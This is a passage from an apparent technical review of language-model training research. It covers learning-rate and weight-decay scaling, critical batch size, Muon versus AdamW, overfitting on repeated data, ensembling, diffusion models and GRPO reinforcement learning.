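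muP's theory holds the number of training steps fixed while the width grows, but developers usually train larger models for longer. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) calls longer training one of the major challenges for transfer. According to *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), recent research suggests that muP helps mainly early in training, and that developers must also adjust weight decay to extend the benefit. Qiu and colleagues found that making weight decay proportional to 1/width was close to the best choice for every optimiser they tested.

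Weight decay affects how fast a network learns. In a network with normalisation layers, doubling all the weights in a matrix often leaves the output unchanged, in which case only the matrix's direction matters. A step of a given length changes the direction of a large matrix less than that of a small one. Weight decay limits the size of the matrix and so determines how fast its direction can change. This would explain why weight decay lowered the loss in Xiao's language models even though they had almost no overfitting to reduce.

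In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), Wen, Dang and colleagues control this speed directly. Their method, Hyperball, gives every update a fixed length relative to the weights, then rescales the weight matrix to its original size. Across networks of 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate varied by a factor of about 1.4 with Hyperball, 3 with AdamW and 4 with Muon. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) combined the same idea with rules for width, depth and training length. A single base rate, tuned on the smallest model, then worked at every compute budget tested. Under its rule for training length, ten times as much data roughly halves the best rate.

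Developers can also fit formulas to their own small runs. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) searched for the best settings at 12 combinations of model size and amount of data, then fitted a curve to each setting. For a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the loss from a full search.

Small tuning errors waste a lot of compute because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. Qiu and colleagues calculate that if loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a difference of about 40% in compute. Researchers who propose new optimisers often use the published GPT-3 settings as their AdamW baseline, even though methods for finding better settings are available. Wen and colleagues found in a 2025 comparison that changing only the learning rate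 in this baseline let a model with about 100 million parameters reach the same loss with half the training.

### The critical batch size

Developers shorten a run by using more chips at once, and the simplest way to occupy more chips is to enlarge the batch. A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, so training needs fewer steps. But once the gradient is accurate, further examples add little. McCandlish and colleagues described the trade-off in 2018:

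(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

Here S is the number of steps needed to reach a chosen loss, and E is the number of examples processed on the way. S_min is the smallest possible number of steps, which a run approaches with enormous batches, and E_min is the smallest possible number of examples, which it approaches with tiny ones. The critical batch size is B_crit = E_min/S_min. Since E is the batch size B multiplied by S, the equation gives

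S = S_min × (1 + B_crit/B)

E = E_min × (1 + B/B_crit)

When B equals B_crit, both brackets equal 2, so the run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

| Batch size, as a multiple of B_crit | Steps, as a multiple of S_min | Examples, as a multiple of E_min |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Going from the critical batch size to ten times that size cuts the number of steps by 45% but multiplies the compute by 5.5. No batch size takes the run below S_min steps. The steps have to happen one after another, because each gradient depends on the weights the previous step produced. If S_min is 100,000 and the hardware needs at least five seconds per step, the run can't finish in less than about 5.8 days, however many chips the developer buys.

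Recent measurements mostly use a looser definition, the largest batch that does not noticeably harm the final loss. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) chose its batch sizes using a formula that other researchers had fitted in 2024, which depends mainly on the number of training tokens D:

critical batch size in tokens ≈ 22.91 × D^0.47

This formula gives a batch size of about 390,000 tokens for a run of a billion tokens and about 4.1 million for a run of 152 billion. The limit looks gradual. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* trained a small model on 10.4 billion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.2 million. With the learning rate tuned for each batch size, the best losses were within 0.001 of each other from 256,000 to a million tokens, and within 0.004 at two million.

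The critical batch size can also change during a run. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) therefore measured it at a series of checkpoints from 1- and 7-billion-parameter language models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) started its large-batch runs at 2 million tokens per batch and doubled the batch size at intervals.

According to the formula, ten times as much data triples the critical batch size, but the number of steps still grows 3.4-fold. A developer can use more chips to process the extra data, but the run still takes longer. Spending more can only partly offset this extra time, which the resource reading leaves out.

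A better optimiser can raise this limit. For a run of 3 trillion tokens, the formula gives a critical batch of about 17 million tokens. Khona and colleagues used 25 million as their standard. Above that, AdamW became less stable and less efficient, while Muon and another newer optimiser, SOAP, still trained well at up to 100 million. But in a model with 30 billion total parameters, tripling Muon's batch to 75 million tokens slightly lowered the average scores on coding and mathematics. All these models were mixtures of experts, which tolerate large batches relatively well. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, the average expert processes only about 3% of the batch, although the shared layers still process all of it.

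### Whether extra layers still help

Residual connections made very deep networks trainable, but a trainable layer can still contribute little. If the residual blocks' outputs are all the same size and point in unrelated directions, their sum after k blocks is √k times the size of one output. The next block's output therefore shrinks relative to this sum, from half its size after 4 blocks to an eighth after 64.

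Researchers have found something like this in real models. *From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes the "curse of depth" in language models, where many later layers contribute little to the final prediction, and reports a similar pattern in protein models. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) found that the second half of a language model's layers mostly refines what the first half produces, rather than combining it into something new.

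*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) found that the share of layers that contribute substantially is about the same in larger models. On this evidence, the number of underused layers grows roughly in proportion to depth. The share did not rise significantly in models trained to reason at length, which might have been expected to need more depth.

Researchers have tried several remedies. One is to divide each block's output by the number of layers, as Bernstein recommends, and adjust the learning rate to match, so that every layer keeps learning. Qiu and colleagues report that this has given better results in deep transformers than weaker scaling. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) examines another remedy, which is to start with a shallow network and add layers during training. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses Attention Residuals. *Kimi K3 Reveals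 How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* explains that each layer draws selectively on earlier layers instead of receiving an equal sum of them all.

Developers have stopped making their largest models deeper. Llama 3 405B, a Meta model from 2024, has 126 layers and DeepSeek-V4 has 61. According to Kimi, Kimi K3 has 93 layers, three fewer than GPT-3, although it has 16 times as many total parameters. This is only weak evidence that deeper models would train badly. Layers run in sequence, so extra depth slows down training and use. Developers might therefore prefer wider models even if every layer worked perfectly.

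### How Muon chooses its steps

AdamW treats the weights as a long list and scales the step for each one separately. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats each weight matrix as a whole. As Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, explain, it first accumulates the gradients in a matrix M, much like the velocity in ordinary momentum. Like any matrix, M can be written as UΣVᵀ, where U and Vᵀ contain directions and Σ contains the singular values. Muon discards Σ:

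new weights = old weights − η × UVᵀ

If the momentum matrix M has singular values of 10 and 0.1, an ordinary momentum step is 100 times larger in the first direction than in the second. Muon's step is equally large in both, which stops a few directions from dominating learning. Muon also keeps the largest singular value of every update constant. Bernstein recommended controlling this value so that the best learning rate doesn't change with width.

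Calculating U and V exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates the result. It divides M by its overall size, which leaves no singular value above 1, and then applies a procedure that replaces each singular value x with

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

After five rounds of the procedure, singular values of 0.9 and 0.01 become nearly equal, at 0.68 and 0.70. The procedure needs only matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

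### How much compute Muon saves

Liu and colleagues, at Moonshot, found that Muon's advantage faded in larger models until they added weight decay and adjusted the size of its updates to match AdamW's. They then trained ordinary transformers with 0.4 to 1.5 billion parameters on the compute-optimal amount of text, and Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the compute. If this result held for the largest models, it would refute the efficiency reading as applied to AdamW.

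The 2025 comparison by Wen and colleagues was much less favourable. They tested AdamW and ten rivals on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the compute-optimal amount of text. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimiser separately, changing one setting at a time until no change noticeably improved the loss. AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much data as the best rivals, including Muon, at 0.1 billion parameters, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. At that larger size, with 193 billion training tokens, AdamW averaged 67.15 on ten tests of language and reasoning, and Muon averaged 66.98. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

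Wen and colleagues attribute most claims of a twofold gain to badly tuned baselines. That can't fully explain Moonshot's result, because Liu and colleagues searched for good AdamW settings and reused them for Muon, which should if anything have favoured AdamW. However, their fitted curves also suggest that Muon's advantage shrinks as compute (C) grows. AdamW's loss falls as C^(−0.054) and Muon's as C^(−0.052), which would reduce Muon's advantage by about 8% for every tenfold increase in compute. The difference between the exponents is too small to be strong evidence.

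Qiu and colleagues suspect that the shrinkage comes from scaling the settings poorly. With muP and weight decay proportional to 1/width, Muon kept an advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Without these rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) also found a steady advantage of 1.55 times, and raised it to 2.01 times by training the size and direction of the weights separately.

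Wen and colleagues' 2026 work partly reconciles these results. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay again saved only about 10%, but Muon with Hyperball saved 20–30%, and more in longer runs. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026) replies that a different learning-rate schedule gives plain Muon the same training behaviour. If so, the gain is real but comes from better tuning rather than a better optimiser.

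The same ambiguity affects other improvements. *Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) re-tested a version of Muon with a modified form of weight decay. With shared settings, it appeared to save a third of the compute. When each method was tuned separately, only about 10% of its advantage in loss remained in the smallest model and 21% in one eight times larger. The models had at most 15 million active parameters, so the upward trend may not continue in larger models.

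### Evidence from larger models

Khona and colleagues ran some of the largest direct comparisons of Muon and AdamW, training mixture-of-experts models with 30 and 72 billion total parameters and using about 5 × 10²² FLOP for each. Muon consistently reached a lower loss. At 72 billion parameters, the model trained with Muon scored higher on coding tests (an average of 63.5 against 59.0) but lower on mathematics (80.8 against 84.0). The Muon run also used twice the batch size and increased it gradually, while the AdamW run kept a fixed batch size, so the optimiser was not the only difference. However, the team carried over AdamW's learning rates to Muon by matching the size of the updates, a method that Qiu and colleagues consider incorrect, and this may have worsened Muon's results.

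Experience with SOAP shows why results from small models can mislead. SOAP rotates the gradient into coordinates that reflect the structure of each weight matrix, then applies Adam. The standard version updates these coordinates only every ten steps or so and leaves out the latest gradient. This delay caused temporary loss spikes in a model with 621 million parameters, but training diverged in one with 8 billion. Updating the coordinates at every step, with the latest gradient included, solved the problem.

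These comparisons mostly count tokens or training steps, which leaves out the time the optimiser itself takes. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon beat AdamW in all 20 paired runs on equal data, but that AdamW was faster in wall-clock time on language models because Muon's calculations took more than half of the training time. Liu and colleagues, however, say that the optimiser usually adds only 1% to 3% to training time.

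Batch size can account for much of this disagreement. For a square matrix of width m, Muon's five rounds cost about 30m³ operations per step, however large the batch is. The forward and backward passes cost 6m² operations per token. With a batch of B tokens, the relative overhead is therefore

30m³ / 6m²B = 5m/B

This is 63% at a width of 1,024 and a batch of 8,192 tokens, but 0.5% at a width of 4,096 and a batch of 4 million tokens.

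The calculation leaves out data movement between chips, which can be substantial because Muon needs the whole matrix at once. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck, because Kimi's many small experts kept most of its matrices small and the software of the time happened to divide them conveniently. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon led at every size when measured by training steps, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses in less time.

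Developers of large language models still seem convinced by Muon. According to *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), it is the main optimiser in the leading open mixture-of-experts models released since 2025 with published recipes. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek chose Muon for most of the model, citing faster and more stable training, and kept AdamW for a few parts such as the input and output layers. These companies had a strong financial reason to compare Muon and AdamW carefully, but they have not published a comparison at full scale.

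Optimisation was therefore probably not solved, in the sense of being efficient, with AdamW, and it is doubtful that it is solved with Muon. The combined method in *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* was 1.58 times as efficient as a strong Muon baseline at 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is equivalent to using 37% less compute. Kimi estimates that Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, but this includes gains from changes to the architecture and the data.

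The resource reading holds up better against this evidence. The reported gains over AdamW shrink with model size in some comparisons and hold steady in others, whereas it would count against this reading if older methods fell further behind as models grew. A forecaster can treat replacing AdamW with Muon as a one-off increase in the training budget of somewhere between 10% and 100%.

### Very long training

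The model with the lowest pretraining loss is not always the best after fine-tuning, the further training developers use to adapt it. Developers also now pretrain for much longer than is compute-optimal. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* puts recent open models at several hundred training tokens per active parameter, compared with about 20 under the usual compute-optimal rule for ordinary transformers.

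Springer and colleagues found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) that extra pretraining on general web text could make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, even though they expected it to help. Researchers call a network's declining ability to learn new tasks loss of plasticity. Fine-tuning also did more damage to what the overtrained models had already learned.

*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) connects the problem to curvature. Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance r raises the loss by roughly

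½ × curvature × r²

Long pretraining tends to increase the curvature of the loss. If the curvature grows fourfold, the same fine-tuning step does four times as much damage to the original abilities. Limited capacity could also explain the damage, because a model that has used all its parameters to fit the pretraining text must lose some of that fit to learn anything else. If capacity is the cause, larger models should take more pretraining data before the damage appears. If curvature is the cause, developers may be able to reduce the damage at any model size by changing the learning rate.

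Longer pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune, but the effect can't be prohibitive at present, since developers have successfully fine-tuned models trained on hundreds of tokens per active parameter. They can't detect the problem from the pretraining loss, though, because it keeps falling while the model becomes harder to adapt. To find out whether they have trained for too long, they have to fine-tune several checkpoints and compare the results.

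## Overfitting when training data are repeated

Language models have mostly avoided overfitting because their developers had plenty of fresh text, but that may not last. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows about fourfold a year while the supply of web text grows by about 3%. A developer who runs short of text can train for more epochs on the same text, but overfitting then becomes a concern again.

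### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. They assumed that a model learns a fixed share of what a token still has to teach each time it meets that token, so each repeat is worth a constant fraction of the one before. Adding up the repeats gives, to a close approximation,

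effective data = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. R* is a constant that the team fitted to their runs. The best-fitting value was 15.4, which makes each repeat worth about 94% of the previous one.

| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of the unique data | Average worth of a repeated token, compared with a fresh one |
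|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 64% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 36% |
| 100 | 16.4 | 16% |

By this formula, a dataset is never worth more than 16.4 times its size in new data, however often it is repeated. Repeating data for a few epochs does little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that trained for a single epoch on 178 billion.

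Muennighoff and colleagues treated excess parameters in the same way. They started from the compute-optimal size for the unique data, about one parameter for every 20 tokens, and replaced R with the ratio of the model's size to that optimum, minus one. The fitted constant was 5.3. A model ten times the compute-optimal size counts as 5.3 times that size, and no model counts as more than 6.3 times. Because extra parameters lose value faster than extra epochs, they advised developers with limited text to use most of their additional compute for more epochs.

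This formula allows extra parameters to become useless but never harmful, so it assumes the overfitting reading. In Muennighoff and colleagues' own experiments, however, loss eventually rose when they added too many epochs or parameters. They excluded the runs where they had noticed this from the fit, and expected that suitable regularisation could prevent the rise.

### Much stronger weight decay

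Kim and colleagues tested that expectation with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute. They began with ordinary settings, including a weight decay of 0.1, which many developers have copied from GPT-3. The loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell over the early epochs and then rose. Even with the learning rate and number of epochs retuned for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The usual settings therefore do not prevent overfitting when training data are repeated.

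The team then tuned the weight decay together with the other settings. These were the best values:

| Parameters | Learning rate | Epochs | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

The best weight decay was 8 to 32 times the usual value of 0.1. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 220 steps with a weight decay of 3.2, compared with about 6,900 steps at the usual value. Stronger decay probably helps because a pattern that is useful for only one passage is reinforced once per epoch and fades in between, while a pattern that recurs throughout the text keeps being reinforced.

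With these settings, every increase in size lowered the loss. The results closely followed

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. This is the test that the overfitting reading calls for, and the reading passes. The largest model had seven parameters for every token, 140 times the compute-optimal ratio. The result also agrees with Nakkiran and colleagues' theorems about regression, in which the best penalty stops larger models from doing worse.

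Under the same formula, going from 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by about 0.3, but going from 1.4 billion to infinity lowers it by only about 0.04 more. A developer with 200 million tokens therefore has almost no reason to build a network larger than 1.4 billion parameters, though a larger one would do no harm. Data still limit the useful size of the model, through diminishing returns instead of overfitting. The team fitted the formula to only four model sizes, but when they repeated the runs with other random seeds, the predicted loss at infinite size moved by at most 0.02.

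### Training several models instead of one

Kim and colleagues found that spare compute was better used to train several copies of a model than to train a larger one. Each copy had its own initial weights and data order, and the resulting ensemble averaged the copies' scores for each possible next token. An ensemble of three copies with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the 3.43 that the formula predicts for an infinitely large single model.

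If the copies were independent, averaging K of them would divide the variance of their predictions by K. The loss approached a limit of 3.34 as K grew, and the excess over that limit shrank roughly as 1/K. The limit fell to 3.27 when each copy trained for more epochs with less weight decay. Copies that overfit more on their own made a better ensemble, presumably because they overfit in different ways.

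The team estimated that an ensemble of infinitely many, infinitely large models would reach a loss of 3.17, compared with 3.75 for the best model under ordinary settings. Ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. This figure relies on two extrapolations to infinity, but the measured gains were also large. The single 1.4-billion-parameter model matched ordinary training on 2.09 times as much text, and an ensemble of five such models matched it on 3.75 times as much. The team found similar gains with up to 1.6 billion tokens, though that is still about a ten-thousandth of the text that large language models train on.

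An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as a single model. Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate an existing one, avoids most of this compute. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best model of that size they had trained directly. Distillation kept 83% of the ensemble's gain. Distilling from a single model of the same size also helped, giving a loss of about 3.43.

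All of these students' information about language came from the original 200 million tokens, so direct training must have left some of it unused, even with the best weight decay. When data are scarce, the efficiency reading is therefore false by a wide margin, at least for small models. The result also matters for forecasts of model size, because a developer with more compute than text might train many models and distil them into a small one, in which case the extra compute would not make the final model larger.

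Which remedy works also depends on the stage of training. When the team continued pretraining an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text, strong weight decay didn't help, but ensembling still did. An ensemble of eight models, each trained for several epochs on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on all 73 billion tokens with the dataset's original settings averaged 39.2%.

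### Larger models and the same text

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, replaced the repetition law with one that allows for harm. They count repeated tokens as if they were fresh, then add a penalty for overfitting. In its simplest form,

penalty = P × R × N / U

where P is a fitted constant. For a given number of repeats, doubling the model doubles the penalty and doubling the unique text halves it. This version fitted even Muennighoff and colleagues' published runs better than their own formula did. Raising the weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut P by about 70%, so a model about three times larger could repeat the same text at the same cost. The penalty did not vanish, and at any fixed weight decay it still grows with the model, which fits Kim and colleagues' finding that larger models need stronger decay.

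The two formulas lead to different choices when text is limited. For 500 million tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the optimum is 950 million parameters and seven epochs under Muennighoff and colleagues' law, but 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs under Lovelace and colleagues'. Lovelace and colleagues trained both models. The larger one reached a loss of 2.88 and the smaller one 2.96, so in this case the shortage of data was a reason to train a larger network.

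In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the harm from repeating training data without weight decay or dropout. When all models trained on the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. But when larger models got proportionally more web text, about four epochs were best at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition, and much of that disagreement arose because only some of them gave larger models more text.

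A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text. The value then dropped faster than the repetition law predicts. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four to five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. The repetition law predicts about 25 epochs for every model. In about a quarter of the runs where Chai and Xiong could make the comparison, repeating the text left the model worse than stopping after one epoch.

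The kind of text matters too. With 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, training for 12 epochs on general web text still produced better models than training for one, but training for 12 epochs on computer code produced clearly worse ones. The order of repetition also matters, and going through the whole collection repeatedly was far better than repeating each portion many times before moving to the next.

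Chai and Xiong's main formula gives a rough idea of what repetition would cost a very large model:

added loss = 0.0203 × (R × N / U)^1.07

The formula gives its result in bits per byte of text. At about four bytes per token, multiplying by 2.8 converts this to the unit used for losses elsewhere in this section. If a developer trains an ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) model with 400 billion parameters for four epochs on 15 trillion unique tokens, repetition raises the loss by about 0.004, which is negligible. With 4 trillion parameters and 20 epochs on the same text, the increase is about 0.3. Both figures extrapolate more than a thousandfold beyond the models used to fit the formula, and weight decay would lower them. They suggest that developers can repeat text a few times with little increase in loss, and that overfitting becomes serious only if they enlarge their models greatly without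 finding more text.

### Contests with limited data

Since early 2026, the research group Q Labs has run a public contest in this setting. Entrants train on 100 million tokens with unlimited compute and try to reach the lowest loss on other text from the same source. According to Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), within a few weeks an ensemble of ten models with 1.8 billion parameters each matched the loss that a standard model would normally need a billion tokens to reach. Each model had 18 parameters per token, more than twice the highest ratio that Kim and colleagues tried.

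*q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes an improved method from the same group. They started with eight heavily regularised models, each trained separately for 32 epochs. The new method trains only two, but raises and lowers the learning rate every two epochs and saves a copy of the model at each low point. Weight decay moves in the opposite direction, so it is strongest just before each save. Later copies also learn from the predictions of the copy before them. A final step uses a little extra text to set how much each copy counts in the average.

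| Method | Total epochs | Loss | Equivalent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight separate models | 256 | 3.048 | about 10 times |
| New method | 256 | 3.003 | about 12 times |
| New method, longer training | 960 | 2.987 | about 12.9 times |

Compute can therefore replace a good deal of data, but each further reduction in loss takes a large and growing amount of compute. The result in the last row took nearly four times as much training as the one above it, and its loss was only 0.016 lower. The improvement on other tasks is less certain than the improvement in loss. At 256 epochs, the new method raised the average score on three question-answering tests from 64.4% to 65.7%, a difference no larger than the standard error on a single test.

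The contest supports the overfitting interpretation with the same qualification as Kim and colleagues' experiments. Mandal and colleagues report that a heavily regularised model with far more parameters than tokens works best in this setting. But they say a single model stops improving within a few epochs, long before the compute runs out. Most of the progress came from combining models.

### Diffusion language models

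Ordinary language models are autoregressive, which means that they predict each token from the ones before it. A diffusion language model learns to fill in blanks instead. The training software hides a random fraction of the tokens in each passage, and the model predicts them from the tokens that remain. When a passage is repeated, the software hides different tokens, so the model has a different prediction task.

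In 2025, several researchers reported that diffusion models learn much better from repeated text than autoregressive models do. According to *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, one systematic comparison, *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), found that diffusion models overtook autoregressive ones once training used enough compute. If the diffusion method itself caused this advantage, developers short of text might have to abandon autoregressive models, even though nearly all the evidence about scaling comes from them.

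Later experiments point to a simpler explanation. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) concludes that the benefit comes mainly from hiding random tokens, and that autoregressive models do as well or better with dropout and weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, then compared the two kinds of model at different strengths of weight decay. These are the losses for models with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens:

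| Weight decay | Autoregressive | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong, tuned for the autoregressive model | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Strong weight decay helped both models and removed the diffusion model's lead. The diffusion figure in the bottom row is only an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the small difference there does not show that the autoregressive model is better. Most of the diffusion model's apparent advantage came from comparing it with a badly tuned baseline, which also happens in many comparisons of optimisers.

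Hiding tokens still helps when weight decay is strong. Xu and colleagues kept the strong weight decay and trained autoregressive models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden. The loss fell by about 0.006 in a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03, from 3.347 to 3.317, in one with 1.4 billion. They estimate that the improvement is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Larger models gained more, which suggests that strong weight decay had not removed all their overfitting. Regularisation for repeated text was evidently still improving in 2026, so the problem was not solved, although the methods were already good enough to make larger models better than smaller ones.

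### Gwern's proposal for much larger networks

All these experiments aim for a lower loss on text like the training text. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern instead proposes training very large networks on very little text so that they generalise as people do. People forget most of what they read and know much less than a language model, but they learn from far less text and make fewer baffling mistakes. Gwern suspects that memorisation causes the difference. On this view, ordinary training settles into the nearest good solution, which is a collection of memorised facts and shortcuts, while a solution based on the underlying rules lies much further away.

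The main precedent is grokking. A small network that learns simple arithmetic may first memorise its examples and fail on every new one, then begin to solve new ones after much more training. Strong regularisation makes this more likely. Waiting for a large language model to do the same would be far too expensive, so Gwern wants to speed up the process with three changes:

- The network would have more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, all used for every token. A network this oversized should offer smooth paths between distant solutions.
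- The learning rate would repeatedly rise to a very high value and fall again. Each rise would throw ("catapult") the network out of its current solution, and each fall would let it settle into a new one. Gwern thinks that weight decay alone would probably not move the network far enough.
- The text would amount to only about 100 million words, filtered to be as varied and free of repetition as possible, so that memorising it would bring little benefit.

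Gwern's own confidence label for the proposal is "unlikely". If it worked, the best network for a small dataset would be larger than any that developers now train on trillions of tokens, which would break the usual link between data and model size. The compute would be manageable, since a single epoch with 10 trillion parameters takes 6 × 10²¹ FLOP if each word counts as one token, about a fiftieth of GPT-3's training. The memory would be harder to provide, because the weights alone would fill 20 terabytes at two bytes each.

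Gwern suggests starting with small models and arithmetic, which language models often get right without having learned a fully general method. Researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1% of problems and look for a training schedule that makes errors on them fall faster as training is scaled up. They would then examine the network to see whether it had learned a real algorithm for arithmetic. A second test would use small image classifiers. Tiny, deliberately chosen changes to a picture easily fool ordinary classifiers. Success would be strong evidence because, Gwern argues, few theories would predict that a long and unusual learning-rate schedule alone could make a small network resistant to such changes.

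A negative result would be harder to interpret. Suppose that catapulted models start with twice the error of ordinary ones, but their error falls as C^(−0.2) instead of C^(−0.1), where C is compute. They would catch up only after compute had grown about 1,000-fold, and a researcher who stopped earlier would conclude that the method was worse. Gwern expects poor early results like these, and also expects catapulted models to do badly on tests that reward memory, so the proposal is difficult to refute without a lot of compute.

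Gwern cites Kim and colleagues and the Slowrun contest as consistent with the idea, because the models in both improved with more parameters, heavy regularisation and many epochs. Mandal and colleagues' method comes closest to the proposal, since it also raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles. But they used the cycles to produce varied models for an ensemble and also changed several other things, so their results do not show that the cycles moved any single model to a solution that generalises differently.

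Some details count against the proposal. Kim and colleagues' best learning rate fell as their models grew, and the regularisation that worked was weight decay, which Gwern expected to be inadequate. Their loss had also almost levelled off at 1.4 billion parameters. Gwern could reply that they searched near the usual settings, where they would never find a distant solution, and that loss is the wrong measure of human-like generalisation. The difference in scale is another reason for caution. The contest models had 18 parameters per token, whereas Gwern's smallest full-sized network would have about 100,000 per word. Gwern knew of essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on repeatedly raising the learning rate in large ones, so it still seems fair to call the proposal "unlikely".

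## Instability in reinforcement learning on large models

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning to make a language model better at tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Developers once used little compute for this stage. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) of reinforcement learning on an early reasoning model, R1-Zero. This was 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute.

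Some developers now use far more compute. Reflection used 10,500 graphics processors over four weeks for its model Beam, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That is up to 7 million GPU-hours. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion total and 23 billion active parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. By the formula 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens, pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or roughly 0.9 million GPU-hours if each processor sustained 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

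Stable pretraining is weak evidence that reinforcement learning will be stable, because in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data instead of learning from a fixed dataset. An update that makes the model worse therefore also makes its next batch of data worse.

### One training step

Many current methods are variants of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. A GRPO step has four parts:

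1. The model generates several answers to each task. Khatri and colleagues usually used 48 mathematics problems with 16 answers each.
2. A checker gives each answer a reward, for example +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong.
3. The software compares each answer with the others for the same task and calculates its advantage.
4. The update makes every token more likely in answers with a positive advantage, and less likely in answers with a negative one.

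The advantage is

A = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

A reward of "correct" or "wrong" carries at most one bit of information about an answer, which in Khatri and colleagues' runs could be about 14,000 tokens long. A pretraining passage of the same length, at a loss of 2 nats per token, contains about 40,000 bits. Much of that is unpredictable detail, but the difference is still very large. All the tokens in an answer also share one advantage, so the update reinforces the mistakes in an answer that was correct by luck and penalises the good steps in a wrong one.

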